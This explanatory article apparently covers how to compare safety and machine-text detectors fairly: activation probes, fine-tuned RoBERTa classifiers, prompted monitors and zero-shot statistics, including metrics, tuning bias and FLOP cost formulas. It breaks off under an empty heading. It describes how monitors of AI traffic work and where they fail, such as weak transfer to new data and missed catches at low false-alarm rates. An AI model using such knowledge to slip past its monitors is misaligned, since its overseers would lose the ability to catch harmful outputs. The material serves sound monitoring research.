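# Matched-budget comparison of detectors and judges: equalising compute and tuning effort

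## What are detectors, judges and budgets?

A detector is a classifier that scores each input for some property, for instance whether a message to a chatbot is harmful or whether a language model wrote an essay. A judge is a language model asked to grade an output, choose between two outputs or check an answer. Companies that run AI systems use both to screen inputs and outputs, and researchers use judges to mark experiments too large to mark by hand.

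Detectors and judges differ widely in the compute, labelled data and tuning they receive. One detector may add a few thousand multiplications per word to a system that is already running, while another requires a second language model with billions of parameters. Some need thousands of labelled examples and others need none. A research team may also try hundreds of settings for its own method and only one for a rival method. In a matched-budget comparison, the tester gives every method the same stated resources or scores every method at each of several resource levels. Readers can then attribute a difference in score to the method rather than to unequal resources.

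### Four kinds of classifier

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built three common kinds of classifier for the same task, so their study is a convenient guide. The task was to flag "high-stakes" conversations, whose text indicates that they could lead to significant harm. One example is a conversation in which a chatbot gives medical or investment advice.

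Their main subject was the activation probe, a small classifier trained on the internal state of a language model that is already running. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer every token has a list of numbers attached to it, its activations. Llama-3.3-70B, the 70-billion-parameter model that McKenzie and colleagues monitored, has 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token at each layer. The simplest probe has one learned weight for each of those 8,192 numbers. It multiplies each token's activations a by the weights θ, sums the products, averages the sums over the S tokens of the conversation, and squashes the result to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

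p = σ( (θ·a₁ + θ·a₂ + … + θ·a_S) / S )

An attention probe adds a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts in the average. To train a probe, the builder finds the weights from labelled examples and also chooses a layer, a way of combining tokens, and training settings such as the learning rate. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that a layer about three quarters of the way up a version of GPT-4o worked best, so a new model or task probably requires a new search. If the monitored model has already produced the activations, the probe needs only one or two multiplications per activation for each item. If the text came from another model, somebody must first run it through the probed model, and most of the compute advantage is lost.

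A fine-tuned text classifier works from the text alone. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, built one to tell human from machine writing. They started from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with 125 million parameters in its base version and 355 million in its large version, and added a single linear layer that turns the model's summary of a text into a score. Training adjusted all of RoBERTa's parameters as well as the new layer. The settings to tune include the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the random seed and the maximum input length, which Shen and colleagues held at 512 tokens. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, trained five classifiers of this type, the largest with about 184 million parameters, in one pass over up to 37,000 labelled texts. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*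 (2026) applies the same method to a larger model, a 2-billion-parameter one from Google, and reports 80 GPU hours of training. Scoring a new text takes one full pass through the classifier.

A prompted language model needs no training. The builder writes an instruction, such as a request to decide whether a conversation is high-stakes, and attaches the conversation. To get a graded score instead of a yes or no, McKenzie and colleagues computed the model's probability for each of two fixed answers, one for high stakes and one for low, and used the relative probability. Tillman and Mossing subtracted the model's raw score for the word "No" from its raw score for "Yes". Tuning mostly means choosing the wording. McKenzie and colleagues wrote four prompt templates and picked one for each model by its results on development data, examples set aside for such choices. Each item requires a pass of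 the model over the instruction and the whole conversation, and a model that writes out its reasoning before answering needs a further step for every token it writes.

A text monitor is a separate language model that scores another system's traffic, whether or not it has been fine-tuned for the task. A judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs. The same kind of model can do either job, and one study can include both. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge to rate the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, and those ratings supplied the labels for evaluating the probes and monitors.

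The remaining kind, the zero-shot statistical detector, is specific to machine-written text. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the detector averages the logarithms of those probabilities. Suppose three tokens in one text have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, and three in another have 0.5, 0.02 and 0.3. Using natural logs, the averages are −0.71 and −1.94. The first text is more likely to be machine-written because, as *Detecting Machine-Generated Long-Form Content with Latent-Space Variables* (2024) explains, a language model builds its text out of relatively probable tokens, while people more often choose improbable ones.

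*DetectGPT* (2023) refines the idea by comparing a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. Alterations usually lower the probability of machine text but may raise or lower that of human text. These comparisons take between 10 and 100 model calls per text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) replaces them with a related statistic that takes one pass. These methods need no training, but the builder still chooses the scoring model and the statistic, and needs some labelled texts to check them. Baidya and colleagues found that their detectors of this kind ranked texts the wrong way round, and that reversing the direction gave a respectable result.

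### Scores, thresholds and error rates

All four kinds produce a score, which becomes a decision only when somebody sets a threshold and treats every score at or above it as an alarm. The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of positive items, such as harmful messages, that trigger an alarm. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative items that do. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either.

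Take 10 harmful messages and 100 harmless ones, and two detectors that give them these invented scores:

| Score | Detector A: harmful | Detector A: harmless | Detector B: harmful | Detector B: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most common summary of such a table is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) defines it equivalently as the probability that a random positive item gets a higher score than a random negative one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Here there are 10 × 100 = 1,000 pairs of a harmful and a harmless message. Detector A ranks 900 of them correctly, since nine harmful messages outscore all 100 harmless ones and the tenth outscores none.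 Detector B also ranks 900 correctly, since each of the ten harmful messages outscores 90 harmless ones. Both therefore have an AUROC of 900/1,000 = 0.90.

At a false positive rate (FPR) of at most 1%, a detector can raise no more than one false alarm among the 100 harmless messages. Within that limit, detector A catches nine of the ten harmful messages with its threshold at 0.9. Detector B catches none, because any threshold low enough to catch one also flags ten harmless messages. The true positive rate (TPR) at 1% FPR is therefore 90% for A and 0% for B. At 10% FPR, B does better, catching all ten while A still catches nine.

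Real detectors behave like this too. Shen and colleagues tested two of their RoBERTa classifiers on FAID, a set of academic texts that neither had seen in training. The classifier trained on peer reviews had an AUROC of 0.785 and caught 34.0% of machine texts at 1% FPR. The other, trained on a mixed collection called MIRAGE, had a much higher AUROC of 0.920 but caught only 4.2% at the same FPR.

Which figure matters depends on what an alarm triggers. At 1% FPR, a service that receives a million harmless messages a day gets 10,000 false alarms, which is a lot if each one blocks a user. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for machine-text detectors, accordingly uses TPR at 1% FPR as its primary measure and AUROC as a secondary one. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a much higher rate, around 20–40%, can be acceptable when an alarm only sends the conversation to a better classifier. Low rates are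 also hard to measure. Tillman and Mossing's test set for harassment has 373 negative examples, so a 1% rate would mean only three or four false alarms.

### What a budget limits

A budget is a limited resource that a method may use. Four of them matter for detectors and judges.

Computation per item is the work needed to score one more message or answer. The usual measure counts only the extra computation that a method adds at inference, beyond what the system already performs, and excludes training. This convention is why probes appear to need so little computation, about a millionth of what a text monitor needs in McKenzie and colleagues' estimate.

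A tuning trial is one configuration (a learning rate, a layer, a random seed, a prompt) that a builder tries before the final test. The builder trains or runs it, then scores it on validation data, which is separate from the test data. Trying four prompts counts as four trials. McKenzie and colleagues tuned both their probes and the competing methods, but caution that a more exhaustive search might change the ranking.

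A probe may beat a prompted monitor because it has access to activations, or only because it learned from labelled examples, whose correct answers are known. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which concerns AI agents that leak secrets, distinguishes these explanations by adding a third classifier that uses weighted word counts and learns from the same labelled examples as the probe. If the probe also beats this classifier, labels alone cannot explain its lead.

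False alarms are also a budget, since each one uses up a reviewer's time or a user's patience. Two methods set to the same target false positive rate (FPR) can still have different rates in practice. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) used a calibration set to choose thresholds targeting a 5% FPR, then measured the results on test data. A probe that averages over tokens caught 98.6% of harmful responses, and Qwen3Guard, a ready-made text monitor, caught 96.8%. But the probe's actual FPR was 19.0% and the monitor's was 5.6%, so comparing their detection rates tells us very little.

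The evaluation axes, the dimensions on which a tester scores the methods, are separate from the budgets. AUROC measures ranking accuracy, and TPR at a low FPR measures recall when false alarms are rare. A third axis is earliness, which Guan and colleagues measured by scoring each response as the model generated it and recording where the first alarm came. A fourth is performance on unfamiliar data, which Shen and colleagues measured by training on nine subject areas and testing on a tenth. *DetectGPT* gives a reason to score this axis separately. Trained detectors matched or beat the zero-shot method on the kind of text they had trained on, but the zero-shot method could move to medical abstracts or German news without retraining.

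A quantity such as computation is a budget when the tester fixes it. Guan and colleagues measured computation instead, so it was an axis in their study.

### Three questions a comparison can answer

A comparison of methods is incomplete until it states what is held fixed. In *COCO*, a guide to benchmarking numerical optimisation algorithms, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) distinguish two options. A tester can set a budget and measure the quality each algorithm reaches, or set a target quality and measure the resources each algorithm uses to reach it. Testers can compare detectors and judges in both ways, and can also ask which method is best when resources do not matter. These invented figures give TPR at 1% FPR for three methods as the computation per item grows. With a larger budget, the builder might average the scores of several classifiers or let the monitor reason for longer.

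| Method | 1 unit | 10,000 units | 100,000 units | 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 45% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Small fine-tuned classifier | cannot run | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Large prompted monitor | cannot run | cannot run | 50% | 70% |

The best method is the probe at a budget of 1 unit, the small classifier at 10,000 or 100,000, and the large monitor at 1,000,000. A fair test sets the same cap for every method and uses each as effectively as possible within it. The test must also cap the other budgets, such as the number of labelled examples. Tillman and Mossing held the task fixed and varied that number. They found that asking the model was a strong option when labels were few, but that probes could do better with enough labels.

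**Which method reaches a required score with the least computation?** For a required TPR of 60%, the small classifier needs 100,000 units, and the large monitor needs more. For 45%, the probe is enough. Computation is the result being measured here, so it shouldn't be equalised. The tester has to use the same target, data and false positive rate for each method, and still give each one equal tuning and labels. McKenzie and colleagues report a result of this kind for a cascade, a system that runs a low-compute classifier on everything and a higher-compute one only on selected items. Running a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on just the 40% of conversations where the probe was least certain matched the score of running it on all of them.

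Hansen and colleagues prefer fixed targets because "ten times cheaper" has a plain meaning, while "twice as good a score" often doesn't. This objection to comparing scores is weaker for TPR, which is the share of harmful items caught, than for AUROC. But a fixed target gives no figure for a method that never reaches it. The probe in the table never reaches 60%, so we can report only that it failed within the range tested.

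**Which method is best with unlimited resources?** In the table, it is the large monitor. To answer this question, each method should get more computation, tuning and data until its score stops rising, even if the methods end up using very different amounts. An equal budget could give the wrong answer, since the small classifier would have scored highest in a test that stopped at 100,000 units. The probe and the small classifier have levelled off by the last column, but the monitor's score is still rising, so 70% is only a lower bound on its best score.

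## Why can unequal budgets name the wrong winner?

Suppose two research teams unknowingly work on identical detectors. The detector's validation AUROC varies with its configuration and follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The first team tries 50 configurations and reports the best, while the second tries only one. The best of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the first team can expect to report 0.85 + 2.25 × 0.02 = 0.895, while the second can expect 0.85. The second team scores higher only if its one draw is the highest of all 51, which happens about 2% of the time. Otherwise, a reader would credit the first team with a better method.

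Part of the 0.045 lead may be real. If some configurations work better than others, the first team has found a good one and its users will benefit. But the lead will vanish on new data if the scores vary only because the validation set is small. In either case, the second team could have achieved the same result by trying 50 configurations too.

Unequal access to labelled data can mislead in the same way, and research on machine-written text has a well-documented case.

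### Specialised detectors against a fine-tuned baseline

In 2019 OpenAI released a RoBERTa classifier trained to recognise the output of the language model GPT-2. Researchers still use it as a baseline that new detectors should beat, usually without retraining it. Shen and colleagues objected that beating it proves little, because the old classifier has never seen the benchmark's training texts. A new detector's lead may come from training on those texts rather than from its design.

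They therefore fine-tuned an ordinary RoBERTa on the training data of each of four benchmarks and compared it with the detector that had done best there. Every run used three passes over the data, batches of 32 texts and a learning rate that depended only on the model's size, so the baseline's settings were not tuned for individual benchmarks. The baseline scores below are for the smaller RoBERTa on IntelLabs and FAID and the larger one on MAGE.

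| Test | Measure | Specialised detector | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs, reviews by GPT-4o | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Anchor: 63.5% | 100.0% |
| IntelLabs, reviews by Gemini 1.5 | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Anchor: 59.7% | 99.99% |
| MAGE, familiar kinds of text | AUROC | Longformer: 0.990 | 0.982 |
| MAGE, paraphrased text | AUROC | Longformer: 0.750 | 0.782 |
| FAID, familiar text | Accuracy | FAID: 95.6% | 93.7% |
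| FAID, new subject area | Accuracy | FAID: 62.8% | 72.7% |
| FAID, new generating models | Accuracy | FAID: 93.3% | 92.7% |
| FAID, both new | Accuracy | FAID: 66.6% | 67.7% |
| MIRAGE, smaller RoBERTa | AUROC | DetectAnyLLM: 0.934 | 0.934 |
| MIRAGE, larger RoBERTa | AUROC | DetectAnyLLM: 0.934 | 0.963 |

The widest gap is on peer reviews. For *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected reviews that people had written for two AI conferences and had five language models review the same papers. Their detector, Anchor, prompts a language model to write a fresh review of the same paper. It converts the fresh and suspect reviews into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and labels the suspect review machine-written if the two are similar enough to exceed a threshold. Yu and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate (FPR) as low as 0.1%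 because a false accusation can damage a reviewer's reputation. RoBERTa beat Anchor for all five language models and at all three FPRs tested. The gap was largest for Llama-3.1, whose reviews neither method had been given beforehand.

On MAGE, a collection of 437,000 texts from ten subject areas and 27 generating models, RoBERTa's rival was Longformer, which was also a trained classifier. Longformer reads up to 4,096 tokens and RoBERTa only 512, and the MAGE paper had attributed Longformer's success to its longer window. RoBERTa scored slightly lower on familiar kinds of text and slightly higher when GPT-3.5 had paraphrased every test item. It also scored higher on four new datasets with machine text from GPT-4, with an AUROC of 0.969 against 0.940. A long window is evidently not necessary for scores at this level. But Shen and colleagues report no spread across random seeds for MAGE, so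 the first two differences, 0.008 and 0.032, may partly reflect chance.

FAID requires detectors to classify text as human, machine or mixed authorship. Its own detector keeps a database of example texts that operators can extend when a new kind of text arrives. Shen and colleagues call the result on familiar text a tie, which is generous to their baseline, because RoBERTa was 1.9 points behind and varied by only about 0.1 points between seeds. It was 9.9 points ahead on student essays for an English test, a subject area absent from its training.

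Shen and colleagues then gave RoBERTa extra tuning data, the benchmark's labelled validation texts for the new conditions, as a counterpart to extending the database. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 91.5% on the new subject area, and from 67.7% to 88.2% when the generating models were also new. These gains show how much local labels help, but the subject area was no longer new to the classifier. They also used only FAID's English texts and took the rival's scores from its original publication, so the test items may not be exactly the same.

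*DetectAnyLLM* (Fu, Guo and Li, 2025) starts from the *Fast-DetectGPT* statistic and fine-tunes the language model that computes it, so that human texts score near zero and machine texts score high. The training data were 500 human texts, each paired with a version polished by GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the same pairs. The OpenAI classifier of 2019 had an AUROC of about 0.51 on MIRAGE, barely better than guessing, so fine-tuning the same kind of model on 1,000 texts was enough to close the whole gap.

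The smaller RoBERTa equalled DetectAnyLLM on AUROC but scored lower on the other three measures. It caught 76.7% of machine texts at 5% FPR, against 77.3% for DetectAnyLLM. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on human and on machine texts) was 87.1% against 88.1%, and its Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarises all four kinds of right and wrong decision, was 0.746 against 0.764. These differences are about as large as the variation between the three seeds, or smaller. The larger RoBERTa led on all four measures and caught 85.9% of machine texts at 5% FPR.

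Shen and colleagues describe the smaller RoBERTa as matching DetectAnyLLM in scale, but it has far fewer parameters. The 0.934 is the average of six scores that Fu and colleagues obtained with GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion parameters, about 22 times as many as the RoBERTa. Matching the models on size would have made the baseline look even better.

However, tuning may have favoured RoBERTa. In one of the six MIRAGE tests, Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-Neo with Qwen2-0.5B, a newer model with half a billion parameters, and DetectAnyLLM's TPR at 5% FPR rose from 75.7% to 85.8%. So DetectAnyLLM's published configuration was not its best, and trying other base models might remove much of the larger RoBERTa's lead.

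### What equal training data leaves out

Shen and colleagues conclude that much of the recent complexity in detector design does not drive performance on familiar text. The evidence is fairly direct for DetectAnyLLM, since both methods learned from the same 500 pairs. But Fu and colleagues had compared DetectAnyLLM with ImBD as well as with the weak 2019 classifier. ImBD is an earlier detector trained on the same data and built on the same language model, and its average AUROC across the six tests was 0.81. Because that comparison was matched, DetectAnyLLM's improvement over ImBD still stands.

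The Anchor result is harder to interpret. Both methods used the same labelled set, which held roughly 11,500 machine-written reviews along with human reviews of the same papers. RoBERTa adjusted 125 million parameters to fit these examples, whereas Anchor has no trainable parameters and used the examples only to set its threshold. A conference organiser who has thousands of labelled reviews should train a classifier. But the comparison doesn't show whether consulting the manuscript helps, because the two methods differ both in what they read and in how much they learn. A cleaner test would train RoBERTa with and without Anchor's similarity score as an additional input.

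Near-perfect detection may also depend on how the machine reviews were generated. Yu and colleagues used one prompting scheme for their main dataset, and each prompt included the conference's guidelines, its review form and a target decision. A classifier trained on thousands of these reviews can learn patterns specific to that scheme. It probably learned more general patterns too, because a RoBERTa trained only on the 500 MIRAGE pairs caught 89.1% of the machine-written peer reviews at 1% FPR. Anchor caught between 81.8% and 88.8% at the same target rate, depending on the language model. The comparison is rough because Anchor's threshold came from separate calibration data, but it suggests that a generic classifier can do well on peer reviews without training on them.

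Detectors trained on one benchmark mostly did poorly on others. The RoBERTa trained on IntelLabs had an AUROC of 0.533 on MAGE, close to chance, and caught 3.4% of machine texts at 1% FPR. OpenAI's 2019 classifier reached 0.725 on MAGE, higher than any RoBERTa trained on another benchmark. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the older generating models in MAGE, whose output resembles what that classifier learned to recognise. Training on pooled data from the other three benchmarks gave an AUROC of at most 0.610 on MAGE.

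A change of subject area alone can make a detector much less reliable. When Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's subject areas and tested it on the tenth, it caught an average of 58.8% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 80.1% on familiar text. It also gave 60.4% of the human-written texts a machine probability of at least 0.95, so someone who kept a normal threshold after moving to a new kind of text would wrongly flag most human-written texts. Combining the original classifier with a second one, adapted using ten labelled examples of each class from the new area, raised the detection rate to 69.0%.

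A zero-shot detector avoids part of this problem because it needs no retraining, but this advantage doesn't show in a comparison that supplies every method with training data. Binoculars, the strongest of the 18 existing detectors that Yu and colleagues tried, compares how surprising a text is to one language model with how surprising another model's predictions are to that same model. With a threshold aimed at 1% FPR, it caught 45.2% of GPT-4o's reviews, 77.0% of Claude's and 85.5% of Gemini's. It also had an AUROC above 0.99 on reviews from three more elaborate reviewing systems, some of which use several steps or simulated reviewer personalities.

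Zero-shot detection does not work everywhere, however. *Fast-DetectGPT* had an AUROC of only about 0.57 on MIRAGE's polished texts. Shen and colleagues' transfer tests include the 2019 classifier but no statistical detector such as Binoculars, so they do not show which type of detector is better for someone who has no labelled examples of the kind of text they want to check.

### Linear probes against trained baselines

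Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) did include a fine-tuned RoBERTa among their baselines in a later study of machine-written text, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*. They ran each text through Llama-3-8B and took the activations of the last token. They compressed the 4,096 numbers at each layer to 100 and trained a linear classifier on each layer. The better of their two probes averages the scores of all layers. They tested it on 16 datasets, four from each of four benchmarks, with 1,500 training and 500 test texts per dataset.

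They list 16 baselines, half of them zero-shot. Five of the supervised ones learned from the same 1,500 texts as the probe:

- RoBERTa, with all its parameters fine-tuned
- BiScope, a classifier trained on a language model's prediction errors
- Text Fluoroscopy, a small neural network trained on activations from one middle layer
- a classifier trained on a single geometric property of each text's internal representation
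- RepreGuard, which uses labelled texts to find a direction in the activations.

The OpenAI classifier of 2019 and EditLens, a detector of AI editing, ran as released.

The probe's lead looks much larger against a released baseline than against a trained one. In one dataset, language models wrote the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. The probe had an AUROC of 0.971 and the released 2019 classifier 0.448, a gap of 52 points (hundredths of AUROC). The fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.936, a gap of 3.5 points. The probe is still ahead, but comparing it only with the 2019 classifier would have exaggerated its lead about fifteenfold.

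The probe's gain over the strongest baseline on each dataset ranged from nothing to 18.9 points, with a median of about 2.7. It was negligible on the four DetectRL datasets, where RoBERTa already scored above 0.999. It was largest on the dataset where a language model had extended human-written Wikipedia paragraphs, so that each positive example mixed human and machine text. When Quaremba and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens instead of taking the last, the probe's AUROC on this dataset fell by 15.5 points. A team that tried only averaging would have reported a lead over RoBERTa of only about 3 points there.

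The probe transferred well to data unlike its training set. When Quaremba and colleagues trained it on one dataset in a benchmark and tested it on another, it beat the best of four trained baselines by 0.4 to 11.9 points, with a mean of 5.7. The 11-point improvement reported in the study's abstract is therefore near the top of the range.

These transfer tests also omit the zero-shot detectors, although a method with no training set can keep the same score whatever data its rival is trained on. Adding Binoculars reduces the probe's lead on scientific abstracts from 7.2 points to 4.4, and on Reddit posts from 7.5 to 3.8. On text from Cohere's language model, Binoculars scores slightly higher than the probe, at 0.931 against 0.927. For a user without suitable labelled data, it is a stronger baseline than some of those Quaremba and colleagues trained.

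The probe also used much more computation per text. Llama-3-8B has about 64 times as many parameters as the smaller RoBERTa, and because other models wrote the texts, there were no activations from generation to reuse. Quaremba and colleagues' tests with smaller models suggest that size does not explain the lead. A probe on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 0.5 to 3.6 points on the four Wikipedia datasets but still beat RoBERTa on all of them. The probe also needed fewer labels. It came close to its best score with 10 to 100 training texts, while RoBERTa improved more slowly.

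Tuning effort is a more serious doubt. Quaremba and colleagues describe a single configuration for RoBERTa, with two passes over 1,500 texts in batches of 32, or only about 94 parameter updates. More passes or another learning rate might have helped, particularly on the mixed paragraphs, so the 18.9-point gain is best read as a lead over RoBERTa with those settings. Text Fluoroscopy has an AUROC of 0.278 on machine-written summaries, even though it trained on texts from the same dataset. It ranks these texts the wrong way round so consistently that its training was probably faulty, and its score is therefore little evidence about the method.

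### Untuned baselines in image classification

Researchers in image classification had found the same weakness some years earlier. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) retuned eight methods designed for learning from few images, typically about 50 per class, along with a standard classifier that used the ordinary cross-entropy loss. They tested them on six datasets ranging from bird photographs to medieval handwriting, with 250 tuning trials per method on two of the datasets and 100 on the other four. The standard classifier averaged 67.9% accuracy. Only one specialised method, Harmonic Networks, did better, at 68.7%, and the next best reached 64.9%.

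The standard classifier was better than its results with default settings suggested. On small photographs of everyday objects, it reached about 46% accuracy with a common choice of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), and tuning raised this to about 58%. A specialised method called Deep Hybrid Networks had originally scored about 8 points above its baseline on nearly the same task. When Brigato and colleagues retuned both, the specialised method's score hardly changed but the baseline improved by almost 12 points, which left Deep Hybrid Networks 4 points behind.

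Their comparison may itself slightly favour the baseline, because they chose the number of trials from preliminary experiments with the standard classifier, and several specialised methods had more settings to tune in the same number of trials.

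## How is running cost measured on one scale?

Quaremba and colleagues ran their probe on a language model with about 64 times as many parameters as the RoBERTa model it beat. That means roughly 64 times as much arithmetic per token, but the gap could be much smaller in seconds or dollars. Matching running costs therefore requires choosing a unit, and every unit leaves something out.

### Units and what they hide

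A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication. Testers can calculate the number of FLOPs from a model's architecture, so the count doesn't depend on hardware or prices. The usual estimate for a language model with P parameters is 2P FLOPs per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of probe by parameter count alone, and checked that the count correlates with other measures of running cost. Parameter count can overstate the compute used by a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models they probed, has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time.

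FLOPs are a poor guide to running time. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) describes a small classifier that reads a reasoning model's activations and stops the model when it starts repeating itself. One prediction takes about 5 milliseconds, while a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 39 milliseconds to process one token. If the classifier is linear, it needs about 7,000 FLOPs per prediction, while the model needs 14 billion per token. The model then uses two million times as many FLOPs as the classifier but takes only about eight times as long. The classifier took the same 5 milliseconds whether it read 1,536 activations or 4,096, so most of that time was probably fixed overhead, such as launching the computation. The classifier still adds only an estimated 0.4% to the model's running time, because it runs about once every 32 tokens.

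Latency also depends on how a classifier fits into the system. In *TRACES* (2026), a small text classifier labels each step of a model's reasoning. Its measured running time agreed with an estimate based on the sizes of the two models, but the system lost further time because generation stopped while the classifier ran. Latency also varies with the number of requests a machine is handling. An operator with many users may care more about throughput, the number of tokens or requests the machine completes per second.

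Tokens are a convenient unit for judges from commercial providers, which rarely publish parameter counts. But *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the same question has a different length for each company's model, because providers divide text into tokens differently and add their own formatting. A plain token count also weights input and output tokens equally. A model can read all its input tokens at once but has to write its answer one token at a time, which occupies the hardware for longer even though the FLOPs per token are about the same. Providers charge more for output tokens. *MARS* (2026), a study of malware analysis, assumed Gemini 2.5 Flash prices of $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens.

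Much of a model's output may be reasoning that the user never sees. *EpiLens* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify scientific papers. An average call has 3,500 input tokens and 1,400 output tokens, but only about 150 of the output tokens are visible. At the prices assumed in *MARS*, a thousand calls would cost $4.55, but leaving out the hidden tokens would give about $1.40. The share of reasoning varies between models. In *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (2026), it was at most 0.1% of Sonnet's output and 70–90% of Qwen's. Counting calls misses these differences, since one call may produce a single word or thousands of tokens.

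Price combines reading, writing and model size in one figure, but it includes the provider's profit and changes with discounts. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) therefore applies one price list, DeepSeek's peak rates on 23 September 2026, to the recorded tokens of every system. It leaves out discounts for off-peak use and for cached input, which is text that the provider has recently processed. The resulting costs are comparable but aren't what anyone paid. This method would overstate the cost of a judge that sends the same long instructions with every item, since much of its input would qualify for the cache discount.

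The choice of unit can change the result of a single comparison. *MARS* compares asking a model directly whether a file is malicious with a longer procedure in which the model makes specific claims and fixed rules score them. On five models, the longer procedure used 8–15% more input tokens and 2.1–2.7 times as many output tokens. The longer procedure also cost 1.20–1.41 times as much and took 1.3–2.3 times as long. On a sixth model, which wrote more when asked directly, it was slightly cheaper and faster.

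### The cost formulas for probes and text monitors

Guan and colleagues used FLOPs to compare four probes on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B with separate text monitors. They counted only the computation that each monitor adds, its marginal cost. In their formulas, L is the text length in tokens, P is the number of parameters in the text monitor, and H is the hidden size, the number of activations per token at one layer. *Reviser* (2026) lists an H of 5,120 and 64 layers for Qwen2.5-32B, and the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) lists the same figures for a version of the model specialised for programming. The example below uses a 1,000-token text and a 4-billion-parameter monitor, the size of Qwen3Guard.

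| Method | Formula | FLOPs in the example | Monitor's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 2H | 10,240 | 781 million |
| Mean probe | LH + 2H | 5.13 million | 1.56 million |
| Rolling probe | 2LH + 2L | 10.24 million | 781,000 |
| Attention probe | 4LH + 5L | 20.49 million | 391,000 |
| Text monitor | 2PL | 8 trillion | 1 |

The last-token probe multiplies H activations by H weights and adds the products, which takes 2H operations. The mean probe adds up the activations of all L tokens, which takes LH operations, and then does the same 2H operations once. The rolling probe scores every token, averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens and keeps the highest average. Scoring takes 2LH operations and the moving average about 2L. The attention probe has a second set of weights, which doubles the scoring operations to 4LH, and weighting the tokens takes another 5L.

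The monitor needs 2PL operations and the rolling probe needs 2L(H + 1), so L cancels and the ratio is P/(H + 1), or almost exactly P/H. With these figures P/H is 781,250, while Guan and colleagues report about 760,000. The difference of roughly 3% may arise because they used the mean text length measured for each method rather than a common one.

The text monitor's formula, 2PL, leaves out the compute for attention, which relates each token to earlier ones. *TRACES* drops the same term because it is normally small compared with the number of parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and a hidden size of 3,584, the term is 28 × 3,584 × L, or about 1.4% of the parameter count at 1,000 tokens. It equals the parameter count at about 70,000 tokens, so 2PL underestimates the compute for very long transcripts.

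The text monitor uses about 780,000 times as much computation as the rolling probe, but replacing it with the probe would reduce the system's total computation by only about 11%. Running the 32-billion-parameter host on the 1,000 tokens takes about 64 trillion FLOPs. The monitor adds 12.5% to that, and the probe adds 0.000016%.

### When are the activations free?

All four probe formulas assume that the host has already processed the text. If another model wrote it, replaying it through the host takes 64 trillion FLOPs, eight times as many as the text monitor uses. Guan and colleagues' probes read layer 48 of 64, so the replay could stop there, but it would still take about six times as much computation as the monitor. In one test, Guan and colleagues replayed text from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At equal length, the full replay takes about 21 times as much computation as the small model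 needed to process the text. They therefore claim that probes save computation only when they reuse the host's own activations.

A company that monitors its own model and can run the probe inside its serving software can therefore reasonably treat activations as free. A university that checks student essays should count the compute needed to produce activations, because no model has processed the essays yet. The same applies to a customer who uses a model through a provider's interface, who usually receives only the text and would have to run it through another model.

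Even the model's owner may need extra computation or memory to use the activations. Some probes read activations from a question appended to the conversation, so the host model has to process additional tokens. Others need activations from many layers at once, which take up memory until the probe reads them.

A fair comparison also lets text monitors reuse computation. An operator can append a question to the conversation and ask the host whether the content is harmful. If the host's processing of the conversation is still in memory, only the new tokens require substantial computation. A 50-token question to the 32-billion-parameter host takes about 3.2 trillion FLOPs, less than half of what the separate 4-billion-parameter monitor needs. A test exaggerates the probe's advantage if it leaves reused computation out of the probe's total but counts a second reading of the whole conversation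 in the prompted host's total.

Leaving training out of the total computation matters when there are few texts to check. Guan and colleagues trained their probes on 20,000 examples, each of which the host model had to process. If the texts are equally long, that takes as much computation as running the 4-billion-parameter monitor on 160,000 texts. A service that handles a million messages a day would save that much computation in about four hours by using the probes instead of the monitor. A researcher with only 10,000 documents to label would use less computation with the monitor.

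### What running systems measure

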